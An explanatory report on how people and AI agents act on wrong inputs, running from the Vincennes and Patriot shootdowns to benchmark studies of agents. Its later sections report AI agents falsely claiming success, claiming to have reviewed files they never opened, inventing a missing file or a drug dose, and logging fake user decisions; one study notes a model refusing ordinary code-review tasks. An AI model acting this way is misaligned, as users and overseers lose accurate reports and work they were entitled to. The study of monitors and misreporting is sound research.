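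The last error was in passing the report on. Whenever there was a gap on the internal voice circuit, the petty officer repeated that the aircraft was descending, because he feared his superiors were forgetting about it. By the end he was reportedly yelling. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence had the true altitude on a display in front of him, but he passed on the report without looking. He testified that he trusted his colleagues. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, and his large screen could not show live altitudes. Because the report had gone through two people, it probably sounded better supported to him than it was.

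The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had decided the matter, because the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading for the ship, had not answered warnings and could have attacked even at 13,000 feet. Crist's view seems more convincing. Rogers had held his fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no signals from a fighter's radar, so evidence against an attack could influence him. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and his decision to fire.

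The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, could also check the aircraft independently. Commander David Carlson of the Sides aimed his missile radar at it, which would probably have made a fighter react. The aircraft did not react and kept climbing, so he concluded it was an airliner. According to Cox, Carlson did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed its more advanced radar gave its crew a better picture.

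The false report reached the public after the missiles had hit. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe initially said the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet.

### Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft

The Vincennes crew were wrong even though the ship's computer was right. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the software of American Patriot air-defence batteries made errors that the crews did not correct. Patriots shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen.

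A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much narrower for a war against Iraq. The battery also sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. It got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. The crew could not tell from a missing reply whether an aircraft was an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code if someone had loaded it. Much of its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not easily compare their radar picture with anyone else's.

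The crew had about one minute to decide. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they believed a missile was coming straight at them, and they had been trained to fire early and trust the system.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It criticised the identification system, the poor sharing of data between air-defence units and the largely automatic operation. Automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If each sortie passed within view of ten batteries, there would have been 410,000 chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, and an error rate of about one in 200,000 would have caused two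 losses. No crew could have learned from experience to expect a mistake that rare.

The board wanted operators to have more control. More control would have helped on the night the Tornado was lost only if the operators had also had a second source of information or a reason to wait.

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected. The US Navy's inquiry, released in December 2025, found that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to the captain, that he had lost track of the situation, and that his team did not help him recover. As on the Vincennes, the correct information was on board, but the people around the captain did not get it to him in time.

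### What helps operators catch errors

Operators need to see the raw data, but the evidence suggests that showing it achieves little by itself. In Skitka's experiment, the gauges were on the same screen as the aid, and the students knew the gauges were accurate. On the Vincennes, the altitude appeared as a number, so anyone checking whether the aircraft was climbing had to compare two readings. Crowe suggested that the large screen show "ascending" or "descending" beside a track. This is probably more useful than adding numbers, because the computer makes the comparison and everyone can see the result.

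An operator who knows only how reliable a system is in general can't tell which report to doubt. The students knew that the aid made mistakes and still followed most of its wrong advice. A confidence figure for each report could help, but only if it drops when the report is wrong. If the software had calculated the figure from how steady the readings were, it would not have dropped when a gauge stuck.

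Skitka tested several other remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, some had orders to verify each instruction, and others learned about the two typical errors and how to avoid them. On average, the students missed 31% of the events on which the aid was silent. Pairs did no measurably better than individuals, although a pair would miss only about 10% of these events if each member missed 31% independently. However, the second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve. The prompts and the order to verify made no measurable difference either.

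Spending a few minutes explaining the errors to students was useful, but they still followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.8 after the usual training. The explanation did not reduce the number of events they missed when the aid was silent.

Unlike an order to verify, a rule that requires a second source can block the action. Crowe pointed out that a crew cannot double-check all its data during combat. He wanted the air-defence officers to confirm the important reports, especially ones that change the situation just before the captain fires. On the Vincennes, confirming the reported descent would have taken seconds. At its speed and rate of climb, the airliner would have risen about 150 feet in five seconds, whereas the reported descent would have lowered it by about 500. In that time it would have come half a mile closer.

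Employers can counter complacency by handing an automated task back to its operators from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* lists this among the remedies that experiments have established, and its computer model of an operator reproduces the effect. Returning the task keeps operators looking at the instruments, but employers lose some of the automation's benefit while operators do the work themselves.

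Planted failures, such as deliberately false reports, can serve a similar purpose. They make errors less rare and let an employer measure how many the operators catch. The measurement is rough when the tests are few. If an operator catches 12 of 24 planted errors in a year, the true rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. The tests also need a secure barrier between them and real action, as was shown in 1979 when a test scenario reached NORAD's live screens.

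More time helps when it brings new evidence or lets someone look for it. A longer wait would probably have saved the Tornado. People reviewed the school in Minab for years but kept renewing an old classification.

### When people do correct machines

Defenders of human oversight can cite Petrov, who judged a Soviet warning of incoming missiles to be false. Accident reports are also a biased sample, because an operator who catches an error usually prevents the accident that would have led to an inquiry. Nobody knows how many wrong alarms and readings people reject on an ordinary day, so the cases above cannot show how often human checks fail.

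Experiments avoid that bias, and their results are mixed. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People who are better than the AI at a task can more easily tell which of its answers to reject, and people who are worse will often override it when it is right.

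Skill at the task is not enough, however. The students without the aid noticed nearly all of the six events it missed, so people could see them. The students with the aid had the same gauges and a similar workload but had partly stopped looking. The officers who rejected NORAD's false warnings had data that had not passed through NORAD's computers, and their main task at that moment was to compare the warnings with that data. The air-defence officer on the Vincennes had the data too, but he was following several other events and already believed he was watching an F-14.

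Finally, the person who notices an error has to be able to stop the action. Carlson had drawn the right conclusion from separate evidence, but another captain, Rogers, had the authority to decide whether to fire. A standing rule to report any conflicting identification would have led Carlson to say "airliner" over the radio while Rogers was still deciding.

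## AI agents that act on wrong inputs

On the Vincennes, a petty officer reported the aircraft's altitude, another officer passed the report on, and Captain Rogers decided to fire. In an AI agent, a single model often reads a tool result, summarises it and acts on the summary, with no colleague who might object.

### How one wrong input spreads through a task

In every round, the model receives one long text, its *context*. This contains the user's request, any written instructions and earlier conversation, descriptions of the tools, and the tool calls and results so far. The model generates its next step from this text, where correct and incorrect numbers look the same.

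Suppose an agent is watching the example tank. The level tool returns 18.4 metres from a stuck gauge, but the true level is 19.6. The agent calculates that the fuel will reach the shut-off level in 38 minutes, when it will take eight. It notes "about 38 minutes left" and plans its next check for half an hour later. Its context now holds several statements that agree with one another, all derived from one bad reading.

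A missing number can do as much damage. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, traced a run in which an agent had to work out how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer. The market valued the buyer at 17.1 times its annual operating profit. The buyer was paying only 4.5 times the profit of the other company, which earned $466 million. The right answer was therefore (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about $5,872 million. The researchers deleted the 17.1 from the notes of an earlier conversation, but left it in a slide deck that the agent could open. The run then went wrong as follows:

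1. The agent reads the notes, which no longer mention the buyer's multiple.
2. It searches the slide deck only for the other company's profit and finds 466.
3. It dismisses as irrelevant the user's instruction to hold the buyer's multiples constant.
4. It multiplies 4.5 by 466 and reports $2,097 million, which is the purchase price.

Both numbers in that calculation and the multiplication itself were correct, so rechecking the arithmetic would not have helped. The instruction in step 3 was the best clue that something was missing. The same agent got the answer right when it had the original notes.

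### Ten models on altered tasks

Xu and colleagues tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two collections. APEX-Agents contains work from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon contains long tasks in ordinary software applications and counts only complete success. The researchers made 12 versions of each task. Each version changed the user's request, the written procedure, the earlier conversation or the tool descriptions by removing something necessary, adding something irrelevant or introducing an error. A separate model checked that each altered task could still be completed, if necessary by asking the user for the missing information.

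| Model | APEX-Agents, original | APEX-Agents, altered | Toolathlon, original | Toolathlon, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

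All ten models scored lower on the altered tasks in both collections, losing an average of 22% of their original score on APEX-Agents and 26% on Toolathlon. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best score on the original APEX-Agents tasks but lost the most on the altered ones, so a high score on clean tasks does not reliably predict how well a model handles bad inputs. More capable models tended to lose less, but with ten models the trend was not statistically significant.

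Toolathlon scores fell most when the user's request lacked information, while changes to the written procedure did the most damage on APEX-Agents. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool cut success by 21 percentage points, compared with about five for removing a tool or listing one that did not exist. A call to a tool that doesn't exist fails with an error message, but a tool with a false description still runs. Each group had only around 20 cases, but the pattern matches the earlier comparison between a blank screen and a wrong number.

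Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after completing the original, to see whether the agent noticed the alterations. In 27 runs, it never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong. In two, it expressed passing doubt. In one, it identified a problem but gave up without asking the user or rechecking the source. The agent never suspected that anyone had altered its inputs. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was accepting a wrong value and carrying it into later steps.

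This is good evidence that agents can fail without noticing anything wrong, but weaker evidence of how often they notice. It covers one model, chosen for its large losses. The sample includes only failures, so, like accident reports, it omits cases in which the agent noticed an alteration and recovered. The model also attempted each version only once, so some of the 30 failures may have been due to chance.

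*AgentPerturb* also leaves out the kind of error that caused the accidents described earlier. Its rules for writing alterations forbade changing numbers, dates or amounts, and most of the deliberate errors were misspelt names, wrong conventions or misleading directions. The alterations to tools changed their descriptions but not their results, so they don't cover a case like a stuck gauge, where a correctly described tool returns a false number.

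### Noisy tools, noisy observations and a robot arm

In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) corrupted the results of agents' tool calls. In customer-service and similar tasks, each call had a 40% chance of going wrong, up to five times per task. Six of the nine kinds of fault were explicit, such as a timeout or a refused login, and the call had no effect. In the other three, which were silent, the call went through but the agent received incomplete, outdated or false data. The researchers tested seven models on ten groups of tasks, and scores fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 points. Most working software would fail far less than 40% of the time, and in a milder test, scores recovered as the faults became rarer.

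When a tool fails temporarily, the agent should try again. If the tool is permanently blocked but another gives the same data, the agent should switch to that one, and if every route is blocked, it should stop and tell someone. Giving a small model notes on which tools could replace each other, and on how often runs had recovered from each fault, raised its success rate under faults from 20% to 37%. But this version of the notes was updated after every task using the benchmark's check of whether the task had succeeded. An agent in ordinary use rarely gets such a check, and its own report of success could be wrong.

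Another remedy is to let agents practise with faulty tools. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models with unclear users and tools that failed or returned truncated, misleading or cluttered results. The larger model then succeeded in 43% of noisy retail tasks, compared with 38% after similar training without noise and 31% with neither kind of training. It also did slightly better on clean tasks. But when every practice run was noisy, the smaller model succeeded in only 13% of noisy delivery tasks, compared with 16% after training without noise and 22% after training on a mix of clean and noisy runs. The trained model made fewer tool calls under noise than before, so its better scores do not show that it had learned to check more.

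Noise did less obvious harm in a game from Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026). An agent moves around a grid to collect keys and sees only the squares near it, some of them wrongly. When noise was the only difficulty, a moderate amount seemed to help GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. But each success rate comes from five games, so one extra win raises it by 20 percentage points, and the improvement may well be chance. The prompt also warned the agents that observations might be misleading, and a broken gauge comes with no such warning.

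In a study of a simulated robot arm, a language model did no worse than a scripted planner under physical and sensor faults. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, had both plan how to pick up a block and put it down, under the same faults and with the same random numbers:

| Fault | Successes with Llama-3 | Successes with the script |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Late sensor reading | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
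| Slipping grip | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Commands shifted beyond the arm's reach | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Late reading and slipping grip | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Damaged plan text | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

Leaving out the last row, both planners succeeded in the same 33 of 60 attempts. This is weak evidence that language models cope well with bad sensors, because the test could hardly have produced a different result. The late reading was only half a second old and put the block 2.5 centimetres too high, within the gripper's tolerance of about 3.5 centimetres. The grip slipped and the commands shifted after the planner had finished, and it had no second turn to respond. The last row is no fairer to the language model, because only its plan passed through a text format, where software rejected the damaged version.

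These studies disagree less than their results appear to. A wrong input does harm when it changes what the agent does and nothing corrects it in time. The error in the robot's stale reading was too small to change the outcome. In the grid game, the agent sees a five-by-five area, and 20 of those 25 squares stay in view when the view moves by one square, so the agent usually gets another look. A customer-service agent may read an order's status once and then issue a refund, without another look that could correct a wrong reading.

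### A changed world or a broken reporter

Looking again helps only if the errors vary. Suppose a game has two buttons, M and W, of which exactly one pays a point. The agent never sees the payout itself, only what a reporter says about it. For four rounds M pays and W does not, and then the reports reverse. Either the buttons have swapped or the reporter has started to state the opposite of every result:

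| Round | Button pressed | Report | True payout if the buttons swapped and the reporter is honest | True payout if nothing swapped and the reporter is lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | W | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | M | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | W | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | M | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | W | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The reports are identical in both histories, however long the game goes on. If the true payout is *v*, an honest reporter gives *v* and a lying one gives 1 − *v*. Swapping the buttons changes *v* to 1 − *v*, and lying about that gives 1 − (1 − *v*) = *v*. A game with both a swap and a lie therefore produces the same reports as a game with neither. By Bayes' rule, the reports cannot change the odds of a swap versus a lie.

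In 2017, Everitt and colleagues studied the general problem as reinforcement learning with a *corrupted reward channel*, where an agent learns from observed rewards that may differ from the true ones. According to *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026), they proved that no strategy can do better than guessing in general unless the form of the corruption is limited. False readings that fit a power grid's equations pose a similar problem. Everitt and colleagues proposed giving the agent richer data about the channel itself.

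### One verified record

The simplest form of that richer data is an independent check of a single round. If a verified record shows that round 5 paid 0, and the reporter said 0, the reporter was honest and the buttons swapped. One record is enough because, under the rules of this game, a reporter who starts lying never stops. No such rule applies to a real gauge, which can stick just after a correct reading.

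Nik Khah gave language models the rules, a history and one verified record, and asked whether the reporter was honest or lying. The models had to answer with one letter. Each saw 64 versions of the game in four different wordings:

| What happened after round 4 | Correct, Qwen 32B | Correct, Llama 70B | Correct, Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter lying, no swap | 93% | almost 100% | 100% |
| Reporter lying, buttons swapped | 94% | almost 100% | 100% |
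| Reporter honest, no swap | 84% | 74% | 62% |
| Reporter honest, buttons swapped | 76% | 52% | 42% |

The two larger models caught nearly every liar but called an honest reporter a liar in 26% to 58% of cases. The smaller Qwen model did so in 16% and 24%.

In the third row, nothing had happened, and the record confirmed what the reporter said. When the reports stayed the same, Qwen 72B called the reporter a liar in 19% of histories without a record and 38% with a record showing that the reporter told the truth. When the reports had reversed, a record that cleared the reporter did help, reducing how often the model blamed the reporter from 100% to 58% of cases.

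Details unrelated to honesty also changed the verdicts. The Qwen models cleared an honest reporter 24 to 35 percentage points less often when the record concerned round 6 instead of round 5. For Llama, the letter that stood for "honest" mattered more. When Nik Khah told Llama that the reporter had not started lying, it answered correctly 96% of the time if nothing had swapped. Adding a record that agreed with the reporter lowered this to 71%. Perhaps the presence of a check suggests that there is something to find, but the experiment did not test any explanation.

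Nik Khah discounts some of these figures. The rules fixed before the experiment required a model to score at least 90% when the prompt contained the answer, since otherwise it might have misread the question. Both larger models fell short in the last row of the table. Another rule required each score to be no higher than the score for a prompt with both the answer and the record. Llama broke that rule in the third row, with 74% against 71%. Under a strict reading of the rules, Qwen 72B's 38% is the only one of the four high figures that passes. If the rules apply to each model's overall score, all three models pass. The rules did not specify which reading was meant.

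The models tested, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, also date from 2024. They are convenient to test because anyone can download them, but they are not typical of current agents. They had to answer with one letter, so they could not first write out that the record and the report were both 0 and therefore agreed. A newer model would probably make that comparison before answering. Nik Khah accepts that written reasoning might help but argues that a single-step answer is what matters when a model acts. That is doubtful for the agents described here, which can usually reason in writing before they call a tool.

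The models did not always act on a correct verdict. In a separate prompt with the same history, Nik Khah asked which of two new buttons would pay. In cases where the Qwen models had correctly identified the reporter as a liar, they still relied on what it said about the new buttons more than 80% of the time.

### When suspicion does harm

An agent that doubts every report will catch every false one, but it will also reject true ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reporters lie, and an agent catches all 50 but also wrongly accuses 38% of the honest reporters, or 361 of them. If it reverses the reports of everyone it accuses, it acts on 361 wrong values, compared with 50 if it had believed everyone. Reversing the reports this agent flags is better than believing everyone only if more than about 28% of reporters lie.

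The balance changes if a missed lie does much more harm than a false accusation, or if the agent responds to doubt by asking for a second source instead of reversing the report. Even then, each false accusation takes up someone's time, and an agent that stopped a third of all fuel deliveries for an inspection would soon cause alarm fatigue. An agent can also distrust the wrong instrument, as the crew did on the A321 with two frozen vanes when they switched off the unit for the third.

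An experiment with only false inputs cannot measure how often an agent rejects correct ones. If Nik Khah had tested only lying reporters, Qwen 72B would have had a perfect score, and so would a program that always answered "lying". *AgentPerturb* and the noisy-tool studies partly avoid this problem because they also include clean tasks, where an agent that doubted everything would presumably do badly. But they count completed tasks and do not report how often an agent rejected a correct input.

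### Comparing the intended change with the actual state

Agents sometimes recover from a faulty step. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) imitated a memory fault by flipping two bits in one of a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. The damaged models often produced tool calls in the wrong format. Depending on the model, they still completed the task correctly in 3% to 26% of the runs with such calls.

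The researchers saw agents recover in two ways. In some runs, the agent found that its intended change had not happened and issued a corrected call. In others, it compared its call with the tool's description, found the mismatch and rewrote the call. Checking the actual state, as in the first case, is the software equivalent of position feedback on a valve. It works whatever went wrong, as long as the agent knows what the state should be and can read it reliably.

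The recovery rates are low, but they do not show how often an agent would recover from a false reading, because the faults were in the model rather than its inputs. Malformed calls are also among the easier errors to notice. Some damaged models produced fluent, correctly formatted actions with the wrong amount or recipient. An agent that has misread the amount it should pay can compare the payment with its intention and find that they match.

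Software can also watch an agent from outside and raise an alarm during the run. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trained monitors on healthy runs of mostly small models, then measured how often they caught different failures in nine sets of real runs:

| Failure | Share caught, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats the same steps | 48% to 100% |
| One tool error leads to others | 17% to 100% |
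| Tool returns badly formatted data | 5% to 50% |
| Tool returns the wrong document | 0% to 20% |

The monitors learn an agent's normal behaviour. An agent stuck in a loop behaves unusually, but one that has received the wrong document may read it, summarise it and finish on time. Comparing each result with the query behind it raised the detection of corrupted content from 28% to 59%, but did not help in systems where the corruption left the text of the result unchanged.

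A stricter program recalculated the agent's final total from the tool results the agent had received. It caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, better on both counts than the statistical monitor. However, if a tool returns a believable false number, the agent's total will be consistent with that number and pass the check. Dubey concludes that catching such values requires a reference from outside the run.

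Dubey also used the alarms to repair runs, returning the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts and letting it continue from there. This recovered 45% of the failures, compared with 16% for sampling again. Fetching the data a second time helps if the fault was temporary. But the stuck gauge on the example tank would return 18.4 metres again, and the agent could learn that the fuel stood at 19.6 only from the flow meters or a dipstick.

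## How often AI agents misreport their own work

An AI agent can send its operator a false report even when all its tools work. Suppose an agent is asked to check the levels in 12 fuel tanks but reads only nine gauges. If it then reports that it checked all 12, nobody has a reason to look at the other three. Published rates of misreporting range from about 2% to about 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted and what they divided it by.

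### False success, overclaim and omission

The state of the system contradicts a false success, such as a report that a jammed valve has closed. An *overclaim* is a claim to have done work that the agent's own record of actions shows it did not do. In an *omission*, the agent leaves part of the work undone and doesn't mention it, but doesn't claim to have done it either. At a fuel depot, the reports might look like this:

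| What the agent did | What it reported | Kind of report |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered a valve shut and got "accepted", but the valve jammed | "The valve is closed" | False success |
| Read 9 of 12 gauges | "I checked all 12 tanks" | Overclaim |
| Read 9 of 12 gauges | "No tank is too full" | Omission |
| Read 9 of 12 gauges | "Nine tanks are fine, and I did not check the other three" | Admission |

The log of tool calls is enough to find the overclaim, but not the false success. The claim is still an overclaim if the three unread tanks turn out to be fine.

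The rates below show how often agents' reports were wrong or incomplete, not how often agents lied. Lying means making a statement the speaker believes is false in order to mislead, and a database or log can't show what an agent believed or intended. In the first row, for example, the agent may have mistaken an acknowledgement for a result.

### What "done" was worth in customer service

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a public test. Agents built on eight families of models served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The test compares the final state of the system with the state the task required, so it can detect a missing refund regardless of what the agent told the customer.

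Advani then searched the last message of each failed run for phrases that claim completion, such as "successfully", and phrases that admit failure, such as "I cannot". A failed run counted as a false success if its last message contained only claims of completion. When Advani checked 200 labels by hand, 91.5% were right. From these counts we can work out how far a customer could trust a message saying "done", if we assume that agents claim every real success:

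| Tasks | Runs | Successes | False successes | Share of "done" messages that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 1,404 | about 177 (45% of failures) | 89% |
| Shop | 4,029 | 3,134 | about 421 (47% of failures) | 88% |
| Telecoms | 4,050 | 3,608 | 15 (3% of failures) | 99.6% |

For the airline, the chance that a task succeeded, given a message claiming success, is 1,404 / (1,404 + 177), or about 89%. The agents succeeded in 78% of airline tasks, so the message should make a customer only somewhat more confident of success. Another 17% of airline failures ended in a message that Advani could not classify. If customers also took all of those as claims of success, the figure would drop to 85%.

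By Bayes' rule, a report of "done" multiplies the odds of success by 1 / 0.45, or about 2.2. If an agent succeeded at only half its tasks and still claimed success in 45% of its failures, "done" would be true 69% of the time. A claim of success is therefore less reliable on hard tasks, where the customer needs it more.

Agents reported between 13% (GPT-5.2) and 79% (Qwen3-Max-Thinking) of their failures as successes. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is trained to reason in writing before it answers, and it tended to reason that the requested action must have worked, without checking whether it had.

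The telecoms figure may be low because the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently, whereas only the agent could change the airline's and the shop's records. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because only one set of tasks was of this kind and it produced just 15 false successes.

These labels also don't show that the agent misdescribed its own actions, because the final state shows only that the task failed. An agent that refunded the wrong amount and accurately reported the refund could still count as a false success.

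Advani also analysed runs of AppWorld, a test with simulated apps for shopping, music and payments. In these runs the agent itself recorded "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody had to interpret its wording. The agent recorded "success" in 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status. The share was 88% on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest.

This is weak evidence about current agents because the models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, date from 2023 and 2024. Advani also had to leave out two agent designs that recorded "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome. All 1,879 runs were failures, so they cannot show what share of "success" records were true.

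### Reviews that skipped files

It is easier to show that an agent has overclaimed when its job is to read files, because software can log which files it opened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test made up of five file-reading tasks. In one, the agent checks 240 mathematical proofs. In another, it reads 221 files of code and decides whether a payments service is ready for release.

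The agent was instructed to explain how it had scoped the review. All the files fit together in each model's context, so no model had to skip any for lack of room. The researchers counted a file as covered if at least one line unique to it appeared in a tool result. A language model then compared the agent's report with the list of files the agent had not covered.

Twelve models produced 1,140 reviews, and 67.9% of these left at least one file untouched. Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, which means that the agent either overclaimed or omitted to mention the gap. The models differed in how they misled:

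| Model | Incomplete reviews | Overclaim | Omission | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Gemini has fewer reviews because it refused the three that involved code. In total, agents covered every file in 366 reviews and falsely claimed to have done so in 409. Even if they also claimed full coverage in all 366 complete reviews, only 47% of their claims would have been true, compared with 89% of "done" claims in the airline tasks.

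Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. This counts against one innocent explanation, that the agents lost track of a few files in a long job, because overclaims should then be most common in reviews that were almost complete.

Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each set of files. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects they could have found, and agents that overclaimed missed 58.2%. Those that admitted a gap missed more, 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete. The harm comes from the unread files, which overclaiming hides from users. Agents reported 83% of defects when all the evidence had entered their context, and only 2% otherwise.

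Of the runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof to sign off, some runs read the proof but restated the wrong step in its usual, correct form. They then approved the proof and reported that they had checked it line by line.

Many agents can start *subagents*, other agents that each do part of the job and report back. In another 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in half the runs and prohibited them in the other half. Requiring them cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600 and raised the share of defects reported from 50% to 70%. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%.

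Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. For a user, the more useful number is the share of all reviews that were misleading, which fell from 46% to about 31% with subagents. However, agents that still missed something were less likely to admit it.

These rates don't apply to agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues used only five tasks, and made them demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce overclaims. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker, Anthropic. The log shows which files an agent touched, but another Claude model judged whether the agent's report disclosed the gap.

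### Broken tools and missing files

Every task in OverclaimBench was possible. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, instead tested what agents report when they cannot do what the user asked. They gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 a set of 200 tasks in which a tool was broken or a file was missing or useless. The table shows how often the agent failed to report the problem:

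| Problem | Average of 11 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading files is broken | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| The file lacks the information needed | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| The file is unreadable, and the agent uses a similar one nearby | 53.6% | 42.5% |
| There is no tool for downloading the file | 72.1% | 72.5% |
| The file to download does not exist | 60.7% | 0.0% |

When the file did not exist, the agents wrote a fake one in 45% of runs on average, without indicating that it was fake. GPT-5 often wrote a substitute file too, but always labelled it as synthetic.

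Guo and colleagues call this *upward deception*, after employees who hide bad news from their superiors. Under their formal definition, a final report counts as upward deception if it makes the task look more successful than the record of the run does, whether or not the agent intended this. In some of the logs, the agent comes closer to lying than in any of the studies above. In one run, an agent looked up the dose of a drug, and its log recorded "Dose found: None". It then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. The agent's context contained the evidence that it had no answer, but this does not show that it meant to mislead.

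### When the test produces the false claim

Many of the tasks with a broken or useless file required an answer in a fixed format, such as one of several options, so the agent had no obvious place to say that the file would not open. When Guo and colleagues removed that requirement, unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi-K2. In the conference version of *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a tool for reporting failure. With this tool, unreported failures fell from 92.5% to 25% when the file reader was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when there was no way to download the file.

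For *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) built a text-based adventure game to measure how much a test's design can cause the false claims it counts. A language model explores a set of places on a limited budget and can end the game by giving a verdict on its quest. Completing the quest immediately ends the game as a win, so a verdict of "complete" is always false.

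At first the model could only declare the quest "complete" or "unreachable", and it chose "complete" in 22 of 40 games. After Bronder added "incomplete" as a third verdict, the model made 7 false claims of completion in 40 games across the same four game worlds, and chose "incomplete" 28 times. In another comparison, false verdicts fell from 18 in 59 games to none in 58 after Bronder added one sentence explaining how a player completes the quest.

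Part of that last drop came from games that ended without a verdict. Only 10 of the 58 games reached one, compared with 43 of 59 without the explanation, because the model used up its budget trying to win. The games with the third verdict also took place later than the others, so something else may have changed in between. All of these results come from one model in one invented world. Verdicts could also be recorded wrongly. In one game the model wrote "But I do not halt yet", and a second model that translated its messages into moves logged this as a verdict of "complete".

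OverclaimBench is less open to this objection. Its agents wrote free text and were asked about the scope of their review, and they admitted the gap in a fifth of the incomplete reviews. The customer-service agents could hand a case over to a human, but they did not see the exact final state that the test required, so some of their false claims of success may be sincere mistakes about what the customer needed.

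### Real coding sessions and user complaints

Records of ordinary use avoid the problems of an artificial test. *SWE-chat* is a public collection of about 6,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. Researchers had a language model judge these sessions, and it found severe overselling in 1.8% of them. Overselling meant that the agent made its work look more complete or better tested than it was. A case counted as severe only if it was blatant or had serious consequences, so the total rate of misreporting must be higher.

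In one coding session, the tool for asking the user questions broke and returned 16 empty answers. The agent recorded a user decision for each one and saved the list for other agents to follow. The user found out only after wondering why no questions had appeared.

Smyth and colleagues also cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, which looked at episodes where an agent departed from what its user wanted. Inaccurate self-reports made up 23% of these episodes, not 23% of all sessions. The episodes became rarer over time, but the share involving false reports grew. False reports could still have become rarer, if other problems declined faster.

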